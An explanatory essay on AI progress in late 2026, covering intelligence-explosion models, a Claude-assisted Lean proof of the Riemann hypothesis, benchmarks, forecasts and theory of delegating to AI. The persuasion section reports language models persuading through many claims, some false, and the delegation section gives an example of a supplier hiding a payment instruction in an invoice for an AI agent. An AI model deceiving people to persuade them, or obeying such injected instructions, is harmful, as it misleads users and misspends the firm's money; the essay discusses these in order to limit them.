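$A$ is the efficiency of AI software, so $A$ doubles when a developer needs half as much compute to reach the same capability. $\dot A$ is how fast $A$ improves, and $R$ is research effort. $\lambda$ is less than 1 when researchers duplicate each other's work. At $\lambda = 0.6$, a thousand times as many researchers make progress only 63 times as fast. $\beta$ is greater than 0 when ideas become harder to find, so a fixed number of researchers achieves a smaller percentage improvement each year.

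Suppose AI systems then do all the research. More efficient software lets a company run more of them on the same chips, so $R$ rises in step with $A$, and the growth rate becomes

$$\frac{\dot A}{A} = A^{\lambda - \beta}$$

Growth accelerates if the ratio $r = \lambda/\beta$ is greater than 1. In the long run, each doubling of research effort doubles efficiency $r$ times.

If $\beta = 0.4$ and the first doubling of efficiency takes six months, the pace of later doublings depends on $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.6$, $r$ is 1.5, the next two doublings take 5.2 and 4.5 months, and in theory infinitely many doublings fit into about four years. With $\lambda = 0.3$, $r$ is 0.75 and the next two doublings take 6.4 and 6.9 months. Whether Good's explosion happens therefore depends on $r$, which somebody could measure.

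*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates of $r$ between 1.2 and 1.9 for three fields of AI research. If $r$ stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. Chan and colleagues stress that the data are limited. Such estimates are also based on progress made while researchers had more and more compute, and it's hard to tell how much they would have achieved without it.

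### What the two papers of September 2026 conclude

On 28 September 2026 Chan and 21 others, including Hinton and OpenAI's chief scientist, concluded that software alone could drive an intelligence explosion. They think productivity gains from automating AI research and development have not reached the threshold needed for this but are probably approaching it. Several authors work for AI companies, though Stan notes that all of them wrote in a personal capacity.

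Their claim about the threshold relies on *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* by Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), so the two papers don't provide independent evidence for it. Cunningham and his eight fellow economists ask when AI progress would accelerate with no further growth in human researchers or compute. They measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks.

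The loop has three steps:

- A model that is one point better raises research effort by some percentage, $x$.
- The extra effort eventually makes software more efficient by about the same percentage, since Cunningham and colleagues put $r$ at roughly 1.
- Each extra 1% of efficiency adds about 0.065 points of capability.

One point therefore leads to another $6.5x$ points. If $x$ is about 15%, the loop returns one point for every point put in, and above that, progress accelerates by itself. To estimate $x$, Cunningham and colleagues used the 16-point difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's staff had estimated that Claude made them four times as productive, which works out at 9% a point. A point gained by other means would then lead to 0.6 more, then 0.34, and so on, a substantial gain of about 1.4 extra points in all, but one that shrinks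 at each step.

Fourfold is very likely an overestimate, as Cunningham and colleagues say. Technical workers in another survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and even twofold would give only 4% a point. But the result is sensitive to $r$, because the threshold is $1/(6.5r)$. At the estimates Chan and colleagues cite, the threshold falls to 13% for $r = 1.2$ and to 8%, slightly below 9%, for $r = 1.9$. This comparison is very rough because the estimates of $r$ come from different data, but it shows that the conclusion "not yet" has little margin if both the high estimate of $r$ and the staff's own figures are right. Cunningham and colleagues also think that $x$ has been rising.

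*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) gives several reasons why an acceleration might stop. It compares AI agents to robots that help pick apples but reach only the low-hanging ones. If training a model involves two processes that each use half the compute, and AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient, the total falls from 100 units to 50.5, so overall efficiency doesn't even double. Some improvements also have low limits. A program that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can't get more than twice as fast on that chip.

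Compute could be the most important obstacle. New methods need testing, and Chan and colleagues accept that, on the limited data available, software alone couldn't cause an explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody outside the companies knows whether experiments must grow that much. The value of some methods also becomes clear only at large scale, in which case better software brings little until a company has bought more chips. Training runs can take three months or more, which would slow a series of ever better AI generations, as experiments do in the variation on Chalmers's example.

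More money could ease the limit on compute. Better models earn more revenue, which pays for more chips to train still better models. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, find that this economic loop and the technical one reinforce each other and can together offset diminishing returns. But the economic loop is slower because factories and power stations take years to build.

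The loop can span several companies. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) presents a model in which companies that share improvements can form a self-amplifying system, even though no single company is self-amplifying alone. In that model, the system can become self-amplifying before anyone sees progress speed up, and progress can also be fast without self-amplification. The pace of progress in a given year is therefore poor evidence of whether an explosion has begun.

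Much public disagreement is partly about words. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models and employs two of the nine economists, notes that some people use "recursive self-improvement" for any feedback from AI to AI research, while others reserve it for fully autonomous improvement or for growth that keeps accelerating. It is already happening by the loosest definition. The two economists think the evidence for any particular obstacle isn't overwhelming, and that nobody can rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Observers also disagree about what is happening. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes in its report on a July 2025 expert workshop that some take the companies' use of AI in research as evidence that full automation is on the way, while others see only an extension of ordinary software tools.

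Cunningham and colleagues think that, in the near term, an acceleration in narrow abilities is more likely than one in broad abilities. Software can often check results quickly in AI research, as it can in mathematics and programming. Systems could therefore improve rapidly in all three fields but slowly at managing a hospital or settling a family dispute. This would be a kind of intelligence explosion without superintelligence in Bostrom's sense.

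### Smith's question about the missing transformation

In July 2026 the economist Noah Smith asked in Noahpinion why the world had changed so little. An AI model had just disproved the 87-year-old Jacobian conjecture, but people still commuted to the same jobs, productivity growth was only fairly good, and America had slightly more long-distance truck drivers than ten years earlier. Smith considers two explanations: the writer Ruxandra Teslo blames bottlenecks such as poor governance, while others suspect that intelligence itself has diminishing returns.

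Suppose a bakery owner's forecasts of daily demand are typically wrong by 11 loaves, and customers' whims would make even a perfect forecaster wrong by 10. A superintelligence with the same records could reduce the error by at most 9%. Now suppose the owner has an excellent forecast but can order flour only once a week. More intelligence would help little here too, because the problem is the supplier. Daily deliveries would solve it, but they wouldn't make demand in the first case any easier to predict.

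Chollet suspects that people are already fairly close to a limit on intelligence. He compares becoming more intelligent to making a ball rounder rather than a tower taller, because the improvements eventually become tiny. He grants that machines have other advantages, like speed and perfect memory, but thinks people can get most of these from their tools. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict, more narrowly, that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams, at forecasting events such as elections, because so much of the remaining error is chance. Smith's own example is the mathematician Terence Tao, who seems superhuman at mathematics but gives ordinary advice about where to have lunch.

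In chaotic systems, further improvements in information also help prediction less and less. If a small error in measuring the weather doubled every day, measuring 1,000 times more accurately would keep a forecast useful for ten more days. Another ten days would require measurements a million times as accurate as the original ones. The investor Clifford Sosin, whom Smith quotes, argues that reasoning fills the gaps between known facts but doesn't produce new ones.

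All of this is plausible for forecasting and for everyday matters such as lunch, but much less so for engineering, where people choose what to build and can avoid designs whose behaviour they can't predict. Designing a better battery, for example, doesn't require forecasting the weather a year ahead. A small advantage can also matter a lot when somebody uses it often. A trader who is right 51% of the time on even one-dollar bets expects to make only two cents a bet, but after 10,000 bets she expects to be $200 ahead and has about a 98% chance of having made a profit. Likewise, when two armies or two companies are close to the same limit, the slightly better one may still win most of the time.

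Smith also argues that machine intelligence could greatly increase productivity even if no system ever surpasses people by as much as people surpass dogs. Smith's reason is that anyone with the money can add more machine intelligence by building data centres, whereas the number of human minds depends on the birth rate.

Both explanations predict the lack of change by mid-2026, so it doesn't settle which is right. A more informative test would be to give a stronger model the same data and permissions as a weaker one and see whether the results improve. If they don't, the users could add permissions, equipment or fresh measurements. If the results still don't improve, a limit to what intelligence can achieve becomes the more likely explanation. Truck driving looks like a case of bottlenecks, given its regulations, expensive vehicles and need for very high reliability. Predicting which families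 will face eviction looks more like a limit, at least with survey data.

### Objections that would survive further progress

If AI kept improving at its current rate, the arguments that it can never exceed people would mostly stop being convincing. Lucas, van Rooij and colleagues, and Landgrebe and Smith would have to explain what machines still lacked as that list got shorter. A long stall would support their arguments, especially if it came in unfamiliar or physical work despite much more compute and data. It would support LeCun's even more, because he predicted where language models would stop improving.

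Chance, chaos and computational hardness would limit even the best systems. For example, if P does not equal NP, as most computer scientists believe, no person or machine can quickly find the shortest route through every possible set of cities. These limits apply to people as well. They restrict how far machines could surpass people at certain tasks, but they give no reason to expect machines and people to be equally good at all the others.

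The obstacles to an explosion are also likely to outlast several more generations of models. Experiments, chip factories and power stations would still take time, even if better systems needed fewer of them. The returns to research could fall below 1 as the easy improvements ran out, and a few good years wouldn't rule this out. But machines could exceed people without an explosion, if steady progress continued for long enough.

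## How AI systems compare with people in late 2026

By December 2026, AI systems had overtaken people at some kinds of mental work. At others, they were still behind when last tested, or nobody had made a fair comparison. The strongest evidence comes from mathematics, especially the proof of the Riemann hypothesis on which Wang based his argument.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The German mathematician Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859, while studying how prime numbers such as 2, 3, 5 and 7 thin out along the number line. He used the zeta function, which for any number $s$ greater than 1 is

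$$\zeta(s) = 1 + \frac{1}{2^s} + \frac{1}{3^s} + \dots = \prod_{p} \frac{1}{1 - p^{-s}}$$

The product on the right has one factor for every prime $p$, so the function carries information about all the primes. Mathematicians extend it to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and Riemann guessed that all its remaining zeros have a real part of 1/2.

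If the Riemann hypothesis is true, a standard estimate of the number of primes below $x$ is never off by more than $\sqrt{x}\,\ln x / 8\pi$ once $x$ is above a few thousand. At a trillion, that allows an error of up to 1.1 million. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the estimate is too high by 38,263. Checking more cases can't prove the hypothesis, because there are infinitely many.

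On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, who had worked with Buckmaster on the fluid equations, posted a four-page note on his website in which he said he believed he had found a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis with Claude. He released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, without a paper. That is seven times the size of Mathlib, the library of mathematics that Lean's users have built, according to Jay (2026) in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*. Anthropic floated on the Nasdaq the same week. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Alpöge called the timing "horrible" and denied the cynical explanation for it.

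A small part of Lean, the kernel, checks proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. A proof can pass this check and still mislead if the theorem in the code differs from the famous problem, or if the kernel has a bug. Mathlib already contained a statement of the Riemann hypothesis, and two comparison tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. To guard against bugs, volunteers ran the proof through several checkers written in different programming languages. Two of these checkers have formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect proof, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

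On 21 November the Lean Focused Research Organization, a non-profit that develops the Lean language, and the Mathlib Initiative declared "full confidence" that the proof of the classical Riemann hypothesis is correct. Alpöge's files also prove a generalized version for Dirichlet L-functions, which are related to the zeta function and describe, for example, how many primes end in 7. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that all five main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms. The generalized result doesn't cover every kind of L-function. The company Axiom Math announced an extension to further functions on 29 November, but it assumes three outside theorems, and somebody still has to check that the code states them correctly, according to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy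 zkrácen o 99,6 %*.

### What Alpöge and Claude contributed

Alpöge chose the starting point, an argument that Sergei Stepanov published in 1969. It proves a counterpart of the Riemann hypothesis in an easier area of mathematics, as Hindustan Times explains, but depends on a tool from calculus that fails for whole numbers. Alpöge says he found a substitute, a chain of transformations called theta lifts, and that Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. Claude suggested the square root of a quantity $X$ in the argument, according to International Business Times' *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026).

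The proof works by setting divisibility against size. A positive whole number that is divisible by 1,024 can't be smaller than 1,024, so an assumption that leads to such a number must be false. In a similar way, primes more irregular than Riemann allowed would lead to mathematical objects too divisible for their size. A longer chain strengthens the contradiction but also makes the errors harder to control. A toy version leaves out the constants and nearly all the difficulty. Suppose a chain of $m$ transformations shows that the irregularity $R$ of the primes up to $x$ satisfies

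$$R \le \frac{x}{m} + m$$

If $x$ is a million, a chain of 10 or 100,000 gives a limit of 100,010. A chain of 1,000, the square root of a million, gives 2,000. In general the best choice is $m = \sqrt{x}$, which makes the limit $2\sqrt{x}$, about the size that the hypothesis requires.

Given such a formula, choosing $m$ takes only school calculus. The hard part is presumably proving that chains of that length stay under control, and Alpöge gives Claude most of the credit for that. He says it "far outpaced me near the finish line" and used mathematics that he has not mastered. His description of Claude's part relies on a machine-written summary, and he warns that it "might make zero sense". He also works for Anthropic, which sells Claude. *Claude face à Riemann*, on menow.fr, points out that the published material doesn't include a procedure that outsiders could repeat with the public version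 of Claude. So nobody outside Anthropic can yet check how he divides the credit.

The contribution of speed is easier to see. The work in Lean ran from 6 October to 16 November, averaging about five lines a second, day and night. Jay reports that the final argument takes up only 6.6% of the code. The rest builds the tools it needs, including much established mathematics that nobody had previously put into Lean. A human team could have written that part, but it would have taken many years. Much of the code was also unnecessary. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, released a version of about 76,000 lines, which an ordinary computer can check in an hour or two.

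Knowledge mattered too, because the proof combines results from many parts of number theory, and few people know all of them well. James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician who won the Fields Medal, says in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* that the proof seems to use "an awful lot of mathematics", but he thinks it is too early to tell how much is conceptually new. His colleague Jonathan Keating says OpenAI's October proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement about the same zeros, used many ideas that people had toyed with, while this one seems at first glance to have "completely different ingredients". The overall plan does draw on earlier human work, Stepanov's proof. But a new combination of known methods can be a major discovery, and mathematicians had not found this one in 167 years.

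### Who understands the proof

In November, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who helped to verify Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, said that mathematicians knew it was correct but "just don't know what the proof is". Alpöge had decided against publishing Claude's written version, which he said ran to more than 250,000 pages. Three days later he admitted that this number was a joke. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the real length as 60,000 pages.

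Other mathematicians have started to explain the argument. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has set out its core in 15 steps. He has also written a 265-page account with the help of three AI systems, but Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) notes that several intermediate results still lack a readable proof. Two other accounts exceed 1,000 pages each. AI drafted much of the text, and nobody has independently reviewed all of it. By early December some number theorists could follow the outline, but apparently no person could vouch for every step from their own understanding.

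A human rival to Alpöge's note, Alessandro Masullo's 940-page claimed proof, came out the same day. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) recounts how about ninety people and their coding agents translated Masullo's argument into Lean and found 293 statements that were false as printed. They also showed that the whole claim depends on one step equivalent to the hypothesis itself, so Masullo had in effect assumed what he wanted to prove.

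The Clay Mathematics Institute has not decided whether to give Alpöge its $1 million prize. Its president, Martin Bridson, said the rules come from "a pre-AI era", according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The rules require that a proof be published, that at least two years pass after publication, and that mathematicians generally accept it. No journal had published a full account by early December, so the present rules don't allow an award before the end of 2028.

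Alpöge and Claude together went beyond what humanity had proved so far, the toughest standard in the earlier comparison. Nobody knows whether Claude would have succeeded without him or with a less expert partner. Only a few months earlier, when Claude produced its partial result on the zeros, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* fairly reported that the hypothesis was no closer to being solved. That is a good reason to be careful about calling any particular problem out of reach.

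### FrontierMath and the persuasion study

A benchmark shows how a system does on many problems chosen by other people, whereas a single proof shows what it can do at its best on a problem its developers chose. The FrontierMath benchmark consists of unpublished problems by professional mathematicians. Each has a definite answer, often a very large number, that a program can check and nobody is likely to guess. The problems in Tier 4, the hardest, resemble short research projects and could take a specialist weeks.

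In July 2025 the best model solved about 5% of the 50 problems then in Tier 4. Epoch AI later found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and published a corrected version in June 2026, with 43 problems in Tier 4. GPT-6 Astra's score of 98%, from September, is for these 43 problems. Astra then solved the last one that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, as QbitAI reported that month in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

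There is little data on people for this comparison. For *Is AI already superhuman on FrontierMath?* (2025), Epoch gave eight teams of mathematicians four and a half hours for 23 FrontierMath problems, most of them easier than Tier 4. The average team solved 19%, and the eight teams together solved 35%, more than any single team. Astra would almost certainly beat any such team, since no small group knows all the fields involved. But each problem's author knew how to solve it, so the result doesn't show that Astra is better than the best specialist on every problem. A model can also reach the right number without being able to prove it is right. OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has had access to many of the problems, although Epoch held some back.

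*AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, compared AI systems with champion debaters and professional canvassers. The systems persuaded people more than the debaters did, and were nearly three times as effective as the canvassers at getting people to donate real money. The donations matter because people can tell a researcher they have changed their mind without meaning it, but giving money away costs them something. The study is a preprint, so other scientists had not formally reviewed it when it came out.

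An earlier experiment suggests why machines do so well here. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain talk with language models about politics. The models that made the most factual claims in a conversation were the most persuasive, but they also tended to make more false claims. A language model can easily recall and type dozens of relevant claims in a few minutes, which a human debater can't do. Much of the machine's advantage may therefore come from speed and data, and some of it from saying things that aren't true. Persuading people this way still counts as ability here, but it isn't what people mean by wisdom in an adviser.

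### How long a task AI can complete

METR's time horizon puts models of very different strength on one scale. METR's staff pay skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and record how long they take. They then run a model on the same tasks and fit a curve to its successes and failures. In a simplified form, the curve is

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{b}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a skilled person needs for a task, $b$ describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and $h$ is the time horizon. When $t$ equals $h$, the model succeeds half the time. A 16-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take a skilled person 16 hours. The model itself may finish such a task in one hour or fail after ten minutes.

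| Model | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 3.5 minutes |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (tested March 2026) | at least 16 hours |

METR corrected its method in March 2026, which reduced the values for recent models by up to 20%. The rows therefore aren't perfectly comparable, but the growth is still obvious. The horizon doubles about every four months, according to recent estimates. At that rate, 16 hours in March would become about 76 hours by December.

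METR warns that time-horizon estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, used 228 tasks, only 31 of which took a person eight hours or more. When a model succeeds at nearly every task, METR has too few failures to tell at what task length its success rate drops to half. METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 14.5 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 6 to 98 hours.

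Success or failure on a single task can change a model's estimated horizon a lot. Suppose a model attempts five tasks that each take a person 32 hours, and $b$ is 0.86, a fairly typical value. The formula gives a horizon of 51 hours if the model completes three of the tasks and 20 hours if it completes two.

A 50% success rate is also a low standard for most jobs. With the same $b$, a model with a 16-hour horizon would reach 80% success only on tasks of about 3.2 hours, and 99% on tasks of about five minutes. The 99% figure extrapolates further than the data justify, but higher success rates do require shorter tasks. An employer who can easily check the result may accept 50%, because the system can try again, but a hospital that can't check a dose before giving it needs far more than 99%.

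METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, with clear instructions and usually a way to score the result automatically. The people METR timed were skilled but new to each task, so an employee who had worked on the same software for years might have finished much sooner.

### Open-ended research

AI does less well when nobody has specified what counts as a good result. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) tested this by giving agents the research questions from two papers written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering without human help, but the papers' original authors judged the results and rejected both. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had much the same result.

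The agents could do the engineering, so they probably struggled to decide what to test or to interpret the results. In the Riemann case, Lean could reject a bad step at once, but no software can check whether an experiment answers the right question. However, two papers are a very small sample, and the authors may have preferred their own approach to a different one that was just as good. Both models are also older than GPT-6 Astra, so the study is better evidence about the summer of 2026 than about December.

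In September OpenAI said it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that does well-defined research tasks of a few days under human direction. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, OpenAI's own figures show that more than half of the successful agent tasks that took four to eight hours had needed human intervention. That count leaves out failed tasks, so fewer than half of all attempts at tasks of that length can have succeeded without help.

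Needing help doesn't clearly put the system below a human intern, because interns need help too. A fair comparison would record how often a junior researcher needed help on the same tasks and how much of a senior colleague's time that help took. The time matters because one sentence of advice and an afternoon of repairs each count as an intervention, though only the repairs would make the system not worth using.

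### Paid work

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) tested AI agents on 240 complete projects that freelancers had already been paid to do, including animated product videos, architectural drawings, games and data displays. The average project had taken a person about 29 hours and cost about $630. The agents received the same instructions and files, and human evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the result as at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent succeeded on six projects, or 2.5%. Common faults included damaged files, missing parts and amateurish quality.

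OpenAI's *GDPval*, published a month earlier, is far more favourable to AI. Experienced professionals in 44 occupations wrote tasks based on their own work, such as drafting a legal brief or a nursing care plan. The tasks took about seven hours on average. Other experts then compared an AI's result with a professional's without knowing which was which. They rated Claude Opus 4.1's work as good as or better than the professional's 48% of the time, and OpenAI reported 71% for its GPT-5.2 that December.

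Both tests measure how well AI does paid work, but in autumn 2025 the leading scores were 2.5% on the freelance projects and 48% on *GDPval*. Most of this gap comes from the choice of tasks. A *GDPval* task is to produce a document, spreadsheet or presentation, and the person who sets it has already gathered the files and decided what is needed. Many of the freelance projects involved video, sound or 3D design, and one missing piece could make the whole delivery worthless. Whether AI can replace an office worker therefore depends partly on how much of the job consists of producing clearly specified documents, and on who specifies them.

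These results are about fourteen months old, so neither number reliably describes AI systems in December 2026. The best score on FrontierMath's top tier rose from about 5% to 98% in the same length of time. Performance on the freelance projects may have improved much more slowly, because software can't grade an animated video the way it can grade a numerical answer, but a low score from 2025 is still weak evidence of a weakness now.

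### Forecasts

Experts give dates many decades apart for when machines will match people at nearly all work, and they are also predicting different things.

| Forecast | When made | Milestone | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, tasks | October 2023 | Unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
| AI Impacts, occupations | October 2023 | Machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply | 2116 |
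| Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | AI beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI Futures Project | April 2026 | AI can replace all of an AI company's programmers | about 2028 or 2030 |

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports an AI Impacts survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The survey asked some of them when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked others when machines would be able to do every occupation. The median date for occupations was 69 years later, even though an occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The wording alone apparently caused the gap, perhaps because "every occupation" makes people think of surgeons and nursery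 teachers, while "tasks" sounds more technical. Quoting only one of the dates leaves out the best evidence of how uncertain both are.

The date from the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, comes with a condition. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists, and 2050 is the median if that happens. The chance of reaching the milestone by 2050 is therefore roughly

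$$0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.4$$

or 40%, so the date at which the overall chance reaches 50% must be later than 2050. The institute itself says that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The panel also answered about half a year before the Riemann proof.

Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, predict when AI will be able to replace every programmer at an AI company. This is a much narrower milestone, since such a system could still be unable to run a law firm. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo's median was about 2028 and Lifland's about 2030. The narrower milestone explains part of the gap between these dates and 2050, but probably not most of it. They expect AI to match top experts at virtually all mental work within a few years of automating programming. That milestone is at least as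 demanding as the institute's definition, so the two groups' forecasts for similar milestones are still more than a decade apart.

Definitions don't explain the other differences well either. The AI Impacts question about tasks includes physical work and requires machines to be cheaper, so it should be harder to satisfy than the institute's. But its median date is three years earlier, even though the researchers answered in 2023, when models were far weaker. The institute's panel includes AI researchers but also economists and policy specialists, who may give more weight to how slowly new technology spreads.

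Most of the remaining disagreement is about what happens after AI can do the programming. Kokotajlo and Lifland think automated programming would speed up AI research enough for AI to gain the other abilities soon afterwards. Someone could accept their date for automated programming and still expect machines to take decades to match people at everything else, if they think that experiments and limited computing power will slow research or that the returns to research will fall.

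## What it is to delegate a task

A forecast of when machines will match people at nearly all work leaves open whether anyone will let them do it. If a system could replace every programmer at a company, somebody there would still give it work, passwords and permission to change the company's software. Managers have long made such decisions about employees, and much of the theory of delegating to machines comes from the study of firms.

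### The parts of delegation

Suppose the firm that receives 200 invoices a month wants an AI system to pay them. It has to settle five things.

- The task: pay each correct invoice by its due date and hold back the faulty ones.
- The discretion: the system may ask a supplier for a corrected invoice but may not agree to a new price.
- The access: it can read the order records and log in to one bank account.
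- The authority: payments below €1,000 take effect without anyone's approval.
- Who answers for the result: the finance director explains mistakes to the owners, and the firm bears the loss.

A system can have access to do things it has no authority to do. If a firm tells a system to keep payments below €1,000, but the system can log in to the firm's account, the bank will still carry out a payment of €5,000. A limit that the bank enforces is therefore safer than an instruction to the system.

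*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) defines delegation as more than splitting a task into pieces: it also transfers authority and responsibility, sets roles and limits, and gives the parties some reason to trust each other. Responsibility is the hardest of these to transfer to software. A clerk who keeps paying false invoices can lose her job, but an AI system has no job or money to lose, so a person or a company has to be responsible for what it does.

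With a chain of agents, it can be hard to say who is responsible. A firm's agent might hire a second agent to check suppliers, which hires a third to look up addresses. Tomašev and colleagues worry that each agent would pass on any request that broke no explicit rule, even if the request no longer matched what the firm wanted. If each handover preserved the firm's intention 95% of the time, the intention would survive five handovers only 77% of the time. Tomašev and colleagues propose that each agent should monitor the one it hired and sign a report on that agent's work.

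How much a person can safely delegate also depends on the task. Tomašev and colleagues list eleven properties of tasks, and the two that matter most here are how easily somebody can check the result and whether anyone can undo it. A person can read and delete a draft email but can't take back a sent one, so a firm might let a system draft emails freely but send them only with permission. Tomašev and colleagues also propose that the delegator keep dividing a task until somebody can check every piece. This suits software, where each piece can have its own test, better than open-ended research, where a study can answer the wrong question even if every piece passes its test.

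For risky work, Tomašev and colleagues would grant an agent access only for as long as the task lasts, and an agent that delegated to another would pass on only the access the second agent needed. This limits the damage when an outsider tricks an agent that has valid access. For example, a dishonest supplier could hide an instruction to pay at once in an invoice that an AI agent will read. The trick could lose money only if the agent can pay invoices as well as read them. They also suggest raising an agent's limits as its record improves, though they point out that an agent could build a good record by accepting only easy tasks.

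### Advice, approval, veto and handover

People can share a decision with a system in four main ways. With advice, the system makes a recommendation and the person decides and acts. With approval, the system prepares a complete action and waits for the person to approve it. With a veto, it acts unless the person says no in time. With a full handover, it acts regardless of what the person thinks, and the person may or may not hear about it later.

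Approval and veto have different results when the person does nothing. Suppose the clerk is ill for a week and nobody replaces her. If payments need her approval, about 50 invoices remain unpaid. If she has a veto instead, the system pays every invoice it judges correct, including about one faulty invoice, since it misses four a month.

The best-known scale of this kind comes from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a report on remotely controlled underwater vehicles. Sound travels through water at about 1,500 metres a second, so a sound signal takes two seconds to reach a vehicle three kilometres down, and the reply takes another two. An operator can hardly guide a mechanical arm inch by inch with that delay, which is a good reason to let a computer on the vehicle do part of the work. The scale has ten levels, paraphrased here in their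 later and better-known form.

| Level | What the computer does | Way of sharing the decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | Person alone |
| 2 | Lists all the options | Advice |
| 3 | Narrows them to a few | Advice |
| 4 | Recommends one | Advice |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves | Approval |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | Veto |
| 7 | Acts, then always reports | Handover |
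| 8 | Acts, and reports if asked | Handover |
| 9 | Acts, and reports if it decides to | Handover |
| 10 | Decides and acts, ignoring the person | Handover |

A single number can't describe most real arrangements, because a computer may do nearly all of one part of a job and none of another. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) therefore divided a task into four stages, each with its own level of automation: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. For air traffic control, they recommended a lot of automation for gathering and analysing information but little for risky decisions.

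Moving up the scale can also give people more control, even though the scale makes every step look like a loss of it. Anti-lock brakes are close to level 10 for one small task, because they release and reapply the pressure many times a second without asking the driver. But they let her steer while braking hard, so she has more control over where the car goes.

Dividing a task into stages shows a problem that the single scale hides. In one firm, a clerk reads the invoices, decides which to pay, and has software send the money. In another, software reads and analyses the invoices, and the clerk decides from its summary which to pay. Both clerks make the decision, but the second knows only what is in the summary.

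### Formal and real authority

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, the economists Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is actual control over the decision. Shareholders, for example, have formal authority over a company's directors but often little real authority.

In their model, a manager and a subordinate look for a project to carry out. Each has a favourite, and some projects would be disastrous. The manager learns which projects are good with probability $m$, and the subordinate does so with probability $s$. If the manager knows, she picks her own favourite. If only the subordinate knows, she does best to accept his proposal, because his favourite is usually of some use to her and a blind choice could be a disaster. His favourite therefore goes ahead with probability

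$$(1-m)\,s$$

although he has no right to decide anything. Suppose $m$ is 20% and $s$ is 90%.

| What goes ahead | Manager has the right to decide | Subordinate has the right to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Manager's favourite | 20% | 2% |
| Subordinate's favourite | 72% | 90% |
| Nothing | 8% | 8% |

The right to decide changes who chooses only when both of them know enough to choose, which happens in 18% of cases ($m \times s$). If the manager's chance of understanding the projects fell to 2%, she would still sign every decision, but her right would change who chooses in less than 2% of cases.

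The same can happen to a person who approves an AI system's proposals. An employee who has to review 600 loan recommendations in an eight-hour day has 48 seconds for each, and most of what she knows about the applicants may come from the system that made the recommendations. She can reject any recommendation but seldom has grounds to. Aghion and Tirole likewise find that overload and urgency transfer real authority to subordinates.

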